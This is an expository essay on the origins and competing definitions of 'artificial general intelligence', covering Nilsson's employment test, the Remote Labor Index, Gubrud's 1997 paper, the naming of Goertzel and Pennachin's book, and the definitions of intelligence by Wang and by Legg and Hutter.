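Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too hard and that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" People do all of those jobs. He was addressing researchers who said they were working towards human-level AI but imagined something much more modest.

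He also corrected the test, in a passage that MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit in California that studies the risks of advanced AI.) Nilsson first wrote that programs must be able to perform the jobs. Later in the article he explained that it only mattered whether employers could automate the jobs, not whether they had. He pointed out that many present jobs will disappear for other reasons, as making buggy whips did. The correction also keeps wages and laws out of the measure. A hotel may keep a human receptionist because guests prefer one, even if a machine could do the job.

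A MIRI article listed four ways to define AGI in practice. The employment test was apparently the most demanding, and the article's author leaned towards it. To make the test usable, MIRI suggested a fixed list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial lorry licence. MIRI noted that this would be a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

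"Human-level" can mean the level of one human or the level of humanity as a whole. Most adults could learn to be a security guard, a proofreader or a hand packer, but at any moment they can do only one or two of the jobs on Nilsson's list. A machine as capable as one of these adults would score close to zero if examiners tested it before any training, and much better if they first gave it the training that a new employee gets. The score therefore depends heavily on Wang's distinction between what a system can already do and what it can learn to do.

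Another objection is to using paid work as the yardstick. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that OpenAI reduces scientific, engineering and social questions to economic ones by defining AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Nilsson's test shares this limitation to some extent, because the Job Bank's list omits bringing up children and caring for a sick relative at home, which require plenty of intelligence. But he used the list as a convenient catalogue of things people can do, and his argument didn't depend on paid work mattering more. Adding unpaid activities to the list would not change the idea. The objection is stronger against an organisation that adopts the definition as its mission, because the definition then affects what it builds.

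### Why Nilsson wanted machines that people could teach

The employment test does not require a general machine. Engineers could in principle pass it with 1,500 separate programs, one for each job title. MIRI describes a smaller version of this, an imaginary "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs of the day in one system. It is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, and it may not be able to transfer what it learns in one area to another.

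Nilsson wanted to reach the goal with "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, partly from teachers. In the summary of his 2005 article, which *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reprints, he argued against automating jobs with special-purpose systems.

One of Nilsson's reasons was that programmers cannot foresee everything. In 1996 he had challenged researchers to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building with no special equipment for robots, a challenge he repeats in his history. The people who worked there would know what the robot's sensors and arms could do, and could give it any task that seemed reasonable for a robot with those abilities. It would have to work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. He thought no builder could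 supply programs in advance for every task the occupants would think of, so the robot would have to plan and learn.

Another reason came from Minsky's 1961 argument that a learning system cannot start with very hard problems. It needs a first problem that it can solve with what it has, then one that it can solve by combining the methods it has just learned, and so on. The only alternatives Minsky saw were for the designers to provide advanced abilities at the start or to rely on an enormous process of trial and error like biological evolution. Nilsson thought researchers had been trying both and had got useful tools but no human-level AI, so he wanted to try the graded sequence of problems. Turing had suggested something similar in 1950, when he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

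The difficulty is deciding how much to build into the child machine. Nilsson asked for a system with "minimal, although extensive" built-in capabilities, which leaves the amount unclear. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had listed abilities he wanted to see in machines: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Nilsson thought a machine might need these abilities before anyone could educate it as people educate children. Computers had none of them at the time, and Nilsson admitted that they would be very hard to achieve, so building the child machine might be most of the work.

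The last slide of his 2008 lecture, headed "Peter Hart's question", makes the same point with a graph of AI's progress, which runs backwards from expertise that people acquire as adults to abilities they have as children. The first entry, in 1970, is a medical diagnostician aged about 40. The next, in 2005, is a "hot-rod driver" of about 20, a reference to the self-driving cars of the time. The last is a ten-year-old child, with question marks for the date.

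In his lecture, Nilsson listed teaching as one of six approaches, along with others such as imitating the brain and simulating evolution. His examples of the teaching approach were Turing's child program, Lenat's plan for Cyc to use its stock of common sense to learn more, and Cassimatis's "cognitive substrate", a small set of basic mechanisms from which more complicated abilities would grow. He wrote on a slide that we will have to wait and see which approach succeeds.

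### The Remote Labor Index

The closest current equivalent to the employment test is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025 in a paper of that name. They give AI agents real freelance projects and count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects, and newer models have since done much better.

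The index scores a machine on the share of projects it can complete, whereas Nilsson would score it on the share of jobs it can do. A paralegal, one of the jobs on his list, completes many pieces of work in a year, but also has to notice what needs doing, ask colleagues for missing documents and remember what a client said months earlier. A machine might complete every piece of work it was given to a professional standard and still be unable to do the job.

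The Remote Labor Index also covers only work that someone can do remotely. About half of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample, including dishwasher, farm worker and security guard, require a physical presence on site. An agent could score 100 per cent on the index and still be unable to do those jobs, so a score of 50 per cent would not mean that machines can do half the jobs on Nilsson's list.

The index may be stricter than Nilsson's test in one respect, because the agent has to do at least as well as a professional, while Nilsson asked only for acceptable work. It is also closer to what he wanted than his own test was, because it scores a single agent on the whole range of projects. A collection of specialised programs cannot raise the score unless someone combines them into one system, whereas many unrelated machines could together account for Nilsson's share of jobs.

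Both measures assess ability rather than employment, so scores on either could rise, at least for a time, without any change in the number of people at work.

### Gubrud's arms race

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knew of was in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about war by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland's physics department. Gubrud wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with tiny machines called assemblers. Gubrud warned that assemblers and artificial general intelligence would have effects far beyond what Pentagon planners then expected.

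He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. His examples included running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. Such a system might imitate the brain but did not have to, and it did not have to be conscious.

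The definition is very close to Nilsson's employment test of eight years later, since both measure a machine by the human work it can take over. It also avoids the confusion around "strong AI" by explicitly not requiring consciousness. Consciousness was irrelevant to Gubrud's subject, because an army that could build weapons without human labour would be dangerous whether or not its machines felt anything.

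Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate between the great powers, but that factories able to copy themselves would be destabilizing. The number of factories would double with each generation, so a country that started one generation late would have half as many as its rival. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* Gubrud mentions a replication time of perhaps fifteen minutes as a typical conceptual picture, though he expected early systems to be slower. At that speed, a country that reacted an hour late would be four doublings behind and have one-sixteenth as many factories. Each side would therefore feel pressure to begin before the other and, once ahead, to strike before it lost the lead. AI mattered to this argument because Gubrud thought that computation equivalent to human intelligence could automate the whole process, so that a shortage of workers would no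 longer slow it down.

He used "general" to make clear that he meant a machine able to replace people almost anywhere, not the AI of 1997. He did not treat the full phrase as the name of a research field, and elsewhere in the paper he writes of "advanced artificial intelligence", "humanoid artificial intelligence" and "superautomation" without distinguishing sharply between them. There is no sign that AI researchers took the term from him.

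### How a book got its title

In Goertzel's account, the name arose again around 2002, when he and Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title was "Real AI", but Goertzel knew this was too controversial and e-mailed friends for better suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but soon decided it was better than the alternatives. He says that he spread the term and in a sense commissioned it, but did not coin it.

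Peter Voss, who contributed to the book, credits more people with the term. Voss and Jovanović (2023) write in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* that by 2001 several researchers had independently concluded that it was time to return to the original vision of AI, and decided to write a book together. In 2002 three of them, Goertzel, Legg and Voss, coined the term for its title.

The accounts agree on the year and the occasion, and they fit Pei Wang's statement that work on the book began in 2001. They differ on who thought of the term. Goertzel's version deserves a little more weight because he declines credit that readers had been giving him, while Voss claims a share for himself. Both may be partly right if Legg suggested the term and the others discussed and adopted it, which some people would call coining it together. Goertzel wrote his account about nine years after the event and Voss about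 twenty-one, so the e-mails would be better evidence than either.

Goertzel says the book came out in 2005, but its publisher, Springer, dates the hardback to 30 November 2006 and the electronic edition to 17 January 2007. The copyright year is 2007, so some people cite the book as 2006 and others as 2007. Most of the chapters date from 2002 and 2003, so a reader going by the publication date would think the contributors were several years behind.

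He also writes that he first met Gubrud at the second AGI conference in 2010. Either the number or the year is wrong, because the first conference was in 2008 and the second in 2009. Someone had already shown him the 1997 paper by the time they met. He readily accepted that Gubrud had used the words first and asked readers to tell him of any earlier use.

According to the book's own, less cautious description, this body of work had never had a name before, and the editors "christen it" artificial general intelligence. But Gubrud had used the words nine years earlier, and Nilsson, McCarthy and others had been calling much the same goal human-level AI. Only the group of people Goertzel and Pennachin had collected had lacked a name. The description distinguished their approach from "run-of-the-mill" AI by its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence in the short term.

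### Objections to the rival names

Goertzel worried about calling a book "Real AI", which would have implied that most AI researchers' work was not real AI. He rejected "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", was insulting and because the term already had a meaning in philosophy.

"Human-level AI" was the most serious competitor, since respected people were already using it. Goertzel thought it set the goal too low, because humans are probably not very intelligent compared with all the minds that could exist. He also found it ambiguous, because although he understood what "human-like" meant, he did not see how to decide whether a radically non-human intelligence was at the human level. He repeated both points in a 2007 article for the journal Artificial Intelligence, which Proulx (2007) summarises.

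The complaint that "human-level AI" lacked ambition is not very convincing, because aiming for the human level did not commit anyone to stopping there. McCarthy's laboratory had written in 1974 of a program with all the intellectual capabilities of a human "and more, if possible". Still, a reader might take the phrase to describe the final goal, and that was a good enough reason to avoid it for someone who expected machines to go far beyond people.

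The objection that "human-level" is ambiguous is stronger. A machine that proves theorems brilliantly but cannot recognise a cup has no obvious level. Nilsson's employment test gives one answer, because it compares results and ignores methods. A machine that could do 80 per cent of human jobs would score 80 per cent, however alien its thinking. But the test covers only jobs that exist because humans can do them, so it would miss the machine's greatest talents if they lay in activities that no person has ever attempted.

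The two terms also differ in meaning, since "human-level" describes how capable a machine is and "general" describes how widely its capability extends. Goertzel (2007) explained AGI as intelligence that can solve more than one kind of problem and can work out for itself how to achieve its goals in a new situation. A machine could do this at well below the human level, as many animals do. In the journal article, he suggested putting talking parrots into Second Life, an online virtual world, where they would learn language from thousands of human users. Such a parrot would be far from passing Nilsson's test, but it could be a modest example of what Goertzel meant by general intelligence.

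The distinction was useful, and people needed both terms to express it. Goertzel disliked the phrase "human-level", but he used it in the title of his article, which begins "Human-level artificial general intelligence", to specify how much general intelligence he meant.

He had doubts about his own term too. "Artificial" suggested an artifice, or tool, and he thought that such machines might not want to be our tools. "General" was inexact because no real system can be good at everything. Theorists had described a totally general intelligence mathematically, but it would need more computing power than the universe contains, so the "general" in AGI meant something between that and a program that only plays chess. Nobody had a completely clear definition of "intelligence" outside some very abstract mathematics. He kept the term because it was recognisably related to the familiar term "AI" and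 recalled the "g factor" in psychology.

A pattern like the g factor in a system's test results is not enough to make the system general in Goertzel's sense. Psychologists noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they use g for whatever the tests have in common, so g describes differences between people. MIRI points out that its Kludge AI could show the same pattern. With more computing power, it would probably improve at many of its separate tasks at once, so versions that scored higher on one task would tend to score higher on others. The system would still be unable to deal with a new kind of problem.

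### A workshop, a conference and a journal

The term began to attract people before the book appeared. In May 2006 Goertzel and Bruce Klein, the president of Goertzel's company Novamente, held a workshop on artificial general intelligence. By then Klein also directed a non-profit called the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute.

Goertzel described the workshop as probably the first large-scale "collision" between academic AI researchers and radical futurists. Participants from universities and industry included Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams, who led IBM's Joshua Blue project to simulate a mind on a computer. Among the futurists were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was concerned with making advanced AI friendly to humans, and Hugo de Garis, who wanted to build artificial brains in hardware. Goertzel was struck by how small the gap between the two sides was.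 He thought many of the academics were more interested in general and even superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work. They had accepted an invitation to a workshop on this subject, so they can hardly have been typical of the profession, but his observation suggests that a separate meeting was attractive because people could discuss interests there that they kept quiet about elsewhere.

Goertzel and Wang edited the workshop papers into a book, which IOS Press published in 2007. It contained more detailed designs than the earlier collection, and one chapter compared four of them, including Goertzel's Novamente and Wang's NARS. In 2008 the community held its first full conference at the University of Memphis, where Franklin taught. The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence followed in 2009, so within about seven years a suggested book title had become the name of a field with its own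 conference and journal.

"Human-level AI" did not acquire such institutions. Its supporters published special issues of existing journals and held workshops, including two on how to evaluate human-level AI that John Laird and Pat Langley organised in Ann Arbor in late 2008 and in Tempe, Arizona, in early 2009. The names may partly explain this, since "human-level AI" described a goal of the existing field, while "artificial general intelligence" sounds like a separate subject that would naturally have its own journal. The people involved also differed. Nilsson, a past president of the main American AI association, had little need for a new one.

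The two groups nevertheless used each other's work. In October 2009 AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to draw up a "roadmap". Twelve people, including Goertzel and Sam Adams, published the results in AI Magazine in 2012 under a title that used both names, "human-level artificial general intelligence". They thought human abilities were too varied for a detailed scale of measurement to be practical, so they adopted a simple overall goal that Nilsson had stated in 2005, automating most of the tasks that people do for pay. They also took a list of requirements for general systems from Laird and Robert Wray. By then some writers treated the names as equivalents. The Foresight Institute put an equals sign between them, and MIRI explained that Nilsson's "human-level AI" was what it had been calling AGI.

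### What the "G" implied about everyone else

By adding the word "general", people who said they worked on artificial general intelligence implied that most of their colleagues worked on something else, which they generally called narrow AI. "Narrow" was a fair description, since few builders of speech recognisers or chess programs would have called their systems general.

Adams and colleagues explain the difference by what happens when the task changes. IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To use its technology for insurance or call-centre support, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and have people score relevant data. Adams and colleagues compare this to brain surgery on a person each time they have to do a new sort of job. Their first requirement for a general system was that new tasks should not require anyone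 to reprogram it. Laird and Wray had asked for a fixed structure for all tasks, but Adams and colleagues allowed the structure to change, even drastically, as long as the system made the changes itself.

Voss and Jovanović distinguish narrow AI from AGI by whose intelligence solves the problem. In narrow AI, they argue, much of the intelligence is that of the programmer, who analyses a particular task and builds the solution into a machine that could not have found it. AGI research should build a system that does this work itself. They add that projects with general aims can also drift away from them under pressure to show quick results, because a team can nearly always improve its score on a particular benchmark by using more human ingenuity. They call this the "narrow AI trap".

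More contentiously, Goertzel did not consider narrow programs stepping stones towards general AI. He praised Deep Blue and the Stanford car that had won a race across the desert, and he agreed that narrow programs had provided useful tools and insights. But he thought one of the big lessons of the previous forty or fifty years was that they had contributed little to general AI. If he was right, most of the field could keep succeeding indefinitely without getting much nearer to its founders' goal.

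Nilsson was more generous to the mainstream, although he shared the goal and regretted that so few people were pursuing it. He had predicted in 1995 that general programs would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. In a 2008 lecture he listed 22 techniques that AI had developed, and asked whether they would help to achieve human-level AI and whether researchers needed more. In his history of the field he called many current laboratory projects "HLAI-friendly", meaning they were likely to produce technology that human-level systems would need. On this view, someone improving a machine-learning method for a bank might be helping to build a general machine without intending to.

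Later events support Nilsson's view about techniques better than Goertzel's. Nilsson's 2008 list includes neural networks and backpropagation, the standard procedure for training them. Today's language models, including those that attempt the whole range of projects in the Remote Labor Index, are neural networks trained with backpropagation. Mainstream researchers developed and refined these methods over decades, largely on narrow problems such as recognising handwriting and speech. Goertzel's claim holds up better for finished programs such as Deep Blue, which nobody extended into a language model.

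In 2023, Voss and Jovanović still thought large language models were extremely unlikely to grow into AGI with minor improvements. They cited problems such as unreliable reasoning and the inability to keep learning after training. They could have made the same argument two years earlier or later about the most impressive system of the time, because their definition concerns how a system acquires its abilities, while Nilsson's employment test concerns only whether the system can do the work.

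## Why researchers could not agree on what general intelligence was

Researchers who adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" agreed that a chess program was too narrow, but disagreed about what it lacked. Some said it was the ability to learn, and others said it was the ability to succeed in many different environments. Pei Wang said it was the ability to cope with too little knowledge and time. One theoretical machine was the most intelligent possible under one of these definitions and had no intelligence under another.

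### Five ways to resemble a human mind

In 2008 Wang sorted definitions of AI by what they require a computer to have in common with a person. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 restatement, describes both the person and the computer by three sequences: what they perceive (P), the internal states they go through (S) and what they do (A). Each type of definition requires something different about the two to match.

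A definition by structure requires that a machine given input similar to the brain's go through corresponding states and produce similar output. The Blue Brain project, which set out to simulate brain tissue in detail, fits this type. Such a definition leads to brain modelling and depends on progress in neuroscience. Wang thinks it confuses intelligence with its human form. An engineer can reasonably try to build a machine that flies, or one that flies like a bird, but an engineer who treats these as the same goal will reject good aeroplanes.

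If only P and A have to match, intelligence is defined by behaviour, and the machine's internal workings don't matter. A program written to pass the Turing test is the obvious example. This definition leads to chatbots and, in a milder version, to computer models that psychologists compare with data from human subjects. But human behaviour depends partly on people's bodies and upbringing, so an intelligent alien would not meet the definition.

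Defining AI by capability means judging a machine by whether it can solve particular problems that people solve. Deep Blue did this with chess, and Nilsson's employment test applies the same idea to paid work. Research based on this definition consists of practical applications, usually with a different technique for each. But it is hard to say which problems require intelligence. If all of them do, AI is the same as computing, and if the only ones that count are those no computer can yet solve, a problem stops being part of AI once a computer solves it.

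Most AI textbooks follow a definition by function, with chapters on functions such as learning, reasoning and planning. For each function, researchers look for an algorithm that turns inputs into outputs as the mind does, even if the particular inputs and outputs differ from a person's. A program that learns to classify things from examples fits this definition. The field then divides into specialities that progress separately, and Wang complains that their results are hard to combine because the specialists started from incompatible assumptions.

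Wang favours a definition by principle, in which the computer follows the same general rule as a mind in connecting everything it has experienced (P) to everything it does (A). Two systems could follow the same rule and behave differently because their experiences differed. Researchers who take this approach, as Wang does with his reasoning system NARS, look for a few principles behind many mental phenomena. Sceptics call this "physics envy", and Wang accepts that most people will doubt such principles exist until someone builds a convincing system from them.

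The boundaries between the five types are not perfectly sharp. Wang cites Allen Newell's 1990 book both as an example of modelling human behaviour and as an attempt to bring the separate functions together. But he denies that the types are parts of one picture, like the parts of the elephant that the blind men touch in the fable. He compares them instead to the views of Mount Lu in a poem by Su Shi, which look like a range from one direction and a cliff from another and can't be pieced together into the mountain. No single machine can fully satisfy all five definitions, because they make conflicting demands. For example, a program built for the Turing test has to do arithmetic slowly and make typing errors, which would be faults in a machine meant to be capable.

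The definition of intelligence also affects what people can sensibly predict. If intelligence is a set of problems that a machine can solve, machines may go far beyond us, as Kurzweil expected. Wang argues that if it is a set of principles, engineers will have to understand those principles to build them in, so the machine may solve more problems than we do but will remain comprehensible. However, someone can know every rule by which a system learns and still have little idea what it will do after years of experience that nobody else has had.

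### Wang's definition

Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which reports how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets a goal for research. To choose a working definition, he borrows four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had used for the concept of probability. The definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. These requirements can conflict, and Wang admits that researchers weigh them subjectively.

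Wang's own definition, from 1995, is that intelligence is a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has insufficient knowledge if it does not know a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and insufficient resources if it cannot carry that procedure out, usually because it would take too long. Wang breaks this down into three conditions. The system is finite, so it has to manage its own memory and processing time. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value the later it comes. It is also open, so nobody restricts what others may tell it or ask it to do, even if this contradicts what it already believes.

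By Wang's definition, a program that sorts a list of names has no intelligence, however useful it is, because it normally has a procedure that always works and enough time to run it. A doctor in a busy emergency department has neither. Patients arrive at any hour, some with conditions she has never seen, and a perfect diagnosis may come too late to help. She has to rely on similar past cases and leave some possibilities unexamined.

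Wang uses "adapt" to mean the attempt, whether or not it succeeds, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past has adapted even if its future turns out to be completely different. He contrasts intelligence with fixed ability, which we call instinct in animals and computation in machines. NARS accordingly starts with few problem-solving skills and acquires them from experience. It may handle the same task differently the second time because its beliefs and priorities have changed.

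### Other definitions in the AGI book

Wang contributed to the book *Artificial General Intelligence*. In its introduction, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the editors Pennachin and Goertzel asked contributors only to make clear what they meant by intelligence, not to agree on a definition. The editors thought the most suitable notion for AGI was "still being discovered".

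The two editors described AGI as software that can solve many kinds of complex problems in many domains and that controls itself, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Whether it would also need to be conscious is a separate question. They defined intelligence as the ability to "achieve complex goals in complex environments", a phrase from Goertzel's earlier work. They admitted that this definition was subjective, because someone has to decide which goals and environments are complex. A creature used to ten dimensions, for example, might find our world as predictable as we find a chessboard. They also expected a roughly human-like AGI to learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and to get better at new types of problem with experience.

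Some researchers did not think human intelligence was very general. Most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. These researchers guessed that any AGI with similarly limited resources would have specialised abilities too.

Their main objection to Wang concerned AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, another contributor. AIXI has unlimited computing power and can solve any problem at least as well as any system with limited computing power. Because AIXI never lacks resources, it is unintelligent by Wang's definition, which the editors found unintuitive. They suggested that Wang had instead identified what they called "efficient intelligence", the ability to achieve intelligence with severely limited resources. In their example, a program that scores 500 on an imaginary computer IQ test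 while running on 5,000 machines is more intelligent than one that scores 100 on a single machine, but ranks lower in efficient intelligence.

The editors also held that a definition should cover what a system does and leave open how it does it. Wang's definition also depends on how a system reaches its answers, because the answers alone don't show whether it adapted or followed a fixed procedure that someone supplied.

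Peter Voss defined intelligence in terms of learning. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reprints his definition, which describes intelligence as the essential, domain-independent skills a system needs to acquire knowledge in a wide range of domains. He summed this up as "the ability to learn anything", and added that an AGI must be able to improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. A machine with a thousand excellent skills but no way to acquire another might achieve many complex goals in complex environments, and so do well by Goertzel's formula, but it would not meet Voss's definition.

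### Seventy definitions

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, was working with Hutter in Switzerland by the mid-2000s. They thought that people were too pessimistic about defining intelligence and that many definitions differed only in wording. Their collection of definitions has 71 numbered entries: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including their own.

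Some of the definitions have little in common. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, while Roger Schank wrote that it "means getting better over time". Lenat and his colleague Edward Feigenbaum defined it as the power to quickly find an adequate solution among what looks like an immense number of possibilities. Legg and Hutter still found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into one definition, that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They left out learning and understanding because, they said, an agent needs both to succeed in such a wide range of environments.

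Legg and Hutter's definition is closer to some parts of their collection than to others. Nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers use the word "goal". None of the 18 from reference works and groups does, but 14 of them mention learning or acquiring knowledge, which Legg and Hutter left implicit. Someone who started from the dictionaries could have arrived at a definition much more like Voss's.

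### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) expressed their one-sentence definition mathematically. An agent chooses actions, and its environment responds with observations and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. The reward replaces instructions because a machine may not understand language. People train dogs in much the same way. The total reward available from any environment is at most 1.

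They took "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they could not give each the same weight and take an average. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58.

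The result is a score for any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves the environment's weight. Deep Blue would score very low on this measure. It would earn a high reward at chess, but chess has little weight because its rules take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue would earn almost no reward in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter show that a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations would score higher.

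An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. Suppose there are only three environments (a row of levers, a maze and a market), whose shortest descriptions take 2, 4 and 6 bits respectively. Realistic environments would need many more bits. Agent A is perfect with the levers but poor in the maze and the market, while Agent B is mediocre with the levers but good in the other two.

| Environment | K | Weight | Reward for A | Reward for B |
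|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levers | 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Market | 6 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0.9 |

A's weighted rewards add up to 0.263 and B's to 0.195. A scores higher even though B does better in two of the three environments and has nearly twice the average reward. Many people would call B the more general agent, which implies weighting the environments more equally than the formula does.

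So "general" has no definite meaning until someone decides how much each environment counts. Giving them all equal weight does not avoid the problem. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally, because gains on some are offset by losses on others. The researcher Bruce Edmonds concluded that universal intelligence was impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems do not apply to their measure, because it does not weight environments equally. This answers Edmonds, but it also shows how much their measure depends on its preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their idea of measuring intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

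K, the length of a program, also depends on the "reference machine" the program is written for, which is roughly a choice of programming language. A language with built-in commands for drawing corridors would make the maze shorter to describe. If another reference machine swapped the lengths for the maze and the levers, so that the maze took 2 bits and the levers 4, B would now win by 0.270 to 0.113, although neither agent had changed.

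Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change like this and that nobody had found an elegant solution. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. The example suggests why, since an agent that earned 0.9 in all three environments would score 0.295 on either machine and beat both A and B. The measure is therefore most reliable for agents that are good at nearly everything, and less reliable for the uneven systems that researchers had to compare.

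The formula is also hard to apply in practice, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Proving that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of these keep running without producing a result, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter therefore called their formula a definition and not a test. They suggested estimating an agent's intelligence by trying it in a large sample of randomly generated environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in his C-Test, a set of letter sequences to complete, and had given the test to people. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, later tried to turn the definition into a practical test. They still called the lack of a precise definition of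 intelligence a fundamental problem in "strong" AI, their term for the quest for generally intelligent machines.

### Should limited resources be part of the definition?

AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure but is unintelligent by Wang's definition. Legg and Hutter argued that including limited resources in a definition of intelligence was "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, they reasoned, a definition need not mention them. If they are not, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the extraordinary machines built with it unintelligent. They added that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

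Wang replied that every intelligence test he knew of had a time limit, stated or implied. He added that people do not usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. He admired the rival definition's exactness and simplicity and did not call it wrong, but he thought it was too far from what people mean by intelligence and not fruitful enough.

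The rat is a good reply to the claim that using fewer resources automatically makes a system more intelligent, but Wang's definition does not imply this. He uses scarcity to describe the conditions under which intelligence is needed. Limits may also be worth mentioning even if they are unavoidable, because a theorist who leaves them out can end up studying a machine that nobody can build. However, the ordinary use of the word "intelligent" does not clearly support Wang. If a visitor from another planet solved all our scientific problems overnight, few people would wait to find out how much computing power it had used before calling it intelligent.

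Wang also objected that in Legg and Hutter's framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This seems mistaken, or at least overstated, because in their equations each new observation can depend on everything the agent has done so far. An agent can therefore knock down a wall and then see that the wall is gone, but it cannot change the underlying law that determines how the world responds.

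The disagreement was more fundamental over a machine that looks up every answer in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter said they did not care how a machine worked if it could solve a huge range of problems, and they gave the same answer to Searle's Chinese Room. Voss and Wang could not take this position, because a table with an answer for everything never has to learn or adapt.

### The 2009 roadmap

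The AGI researchers who drew up the 2009 roadmap began without a clear starting point or an agreed destination. Adams and colleagues reported that researchers could generally agree on Nilsson's practical goal but not on a definition of general intelligence, and that there were nearly as many designs as researchers.

The group pointed out that Legg and Hutter's formula, even if everyone accepted it, would not define "human-level" intelligence. People are much more general than a chess program but much less general than AIXI, and their abilities are biased towards the kind of environment in which human intelligence develops. Nobody knew how to describe that class of environments formally.

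The group instead used the development of a child into an adult as a rough scale and placed several scenarios along it. In one, a system has to learn video games that its developers have never seen. In another, based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee. It may ask the householder questions but gets no physical help. The group also listed 14 broad areas of human competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction. If a system did well on tasks covering half of these areas, in several scenarios, its creators could justifiably claim very substantial progress.

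The group deliberately did not specify the order in which a system should acquire these competences. Some teams began with perception and movement, others with language and inference, and any fixed order would have favoured some designs over others. This compromise let researchers compare results without giving up their own theories. Its weakness, as with Nilsson's employment test, was that engineers could pass by writing a separate program for each task. The group hoped to make this harder by using broad families of tasks, many of which required learning.

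### Explaining the disagreement

One explanation is that researchers had different goals. Legg and Hutter wanted powerful and flexible machines, so for them a giant lookup table was as good as a clever algorithm. A psychologist who wanted to understand human thought would learn very little from the table. Different goals explain the differences between Wang's five types well, because supporters of each type were often doing different kinds of research under one name. But they don't explain the arguments among Wang, Goertzel, Hutter and Voss as well, since all four wanted a general-purpose machine and contributed to the same book about building one.

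Another explanation is that the field had no accepted theory of intelligence. Many sciences arrive at good definitions late, and a better theory might have removed part of this dispute. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that certain internal structures might turn out to be necessary for any sufficiently intelligent system, but that psychology and AI were far from being able to check this. If somebody proved that a machine with limited resources can succeed in many environments only by adapting as Wang describes, his definition and Legg and Hutter's would apply to the same buildable machines. But the researchers would still disagree about AIXI, because both sides already knew exactly what it does, and no discovery about minds would settle whether to call it intelligent.

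Researchers were also committed to their own designs, and each definition closely suited its supporter's work. NARS is built to reason with insufficient knowledge and resources. Voss's company was developing a system that learned, and its first target was the cognitive level of a small mammal. Legg and Hutter are the clearest example. They presented their formula as a formalisation of what experts meant by intelligence, but also stated that they had derived it from an earlier ranking of agents. Hutter had constructed that ranking to reflect the equations for AIXI, so AIXI comes first.

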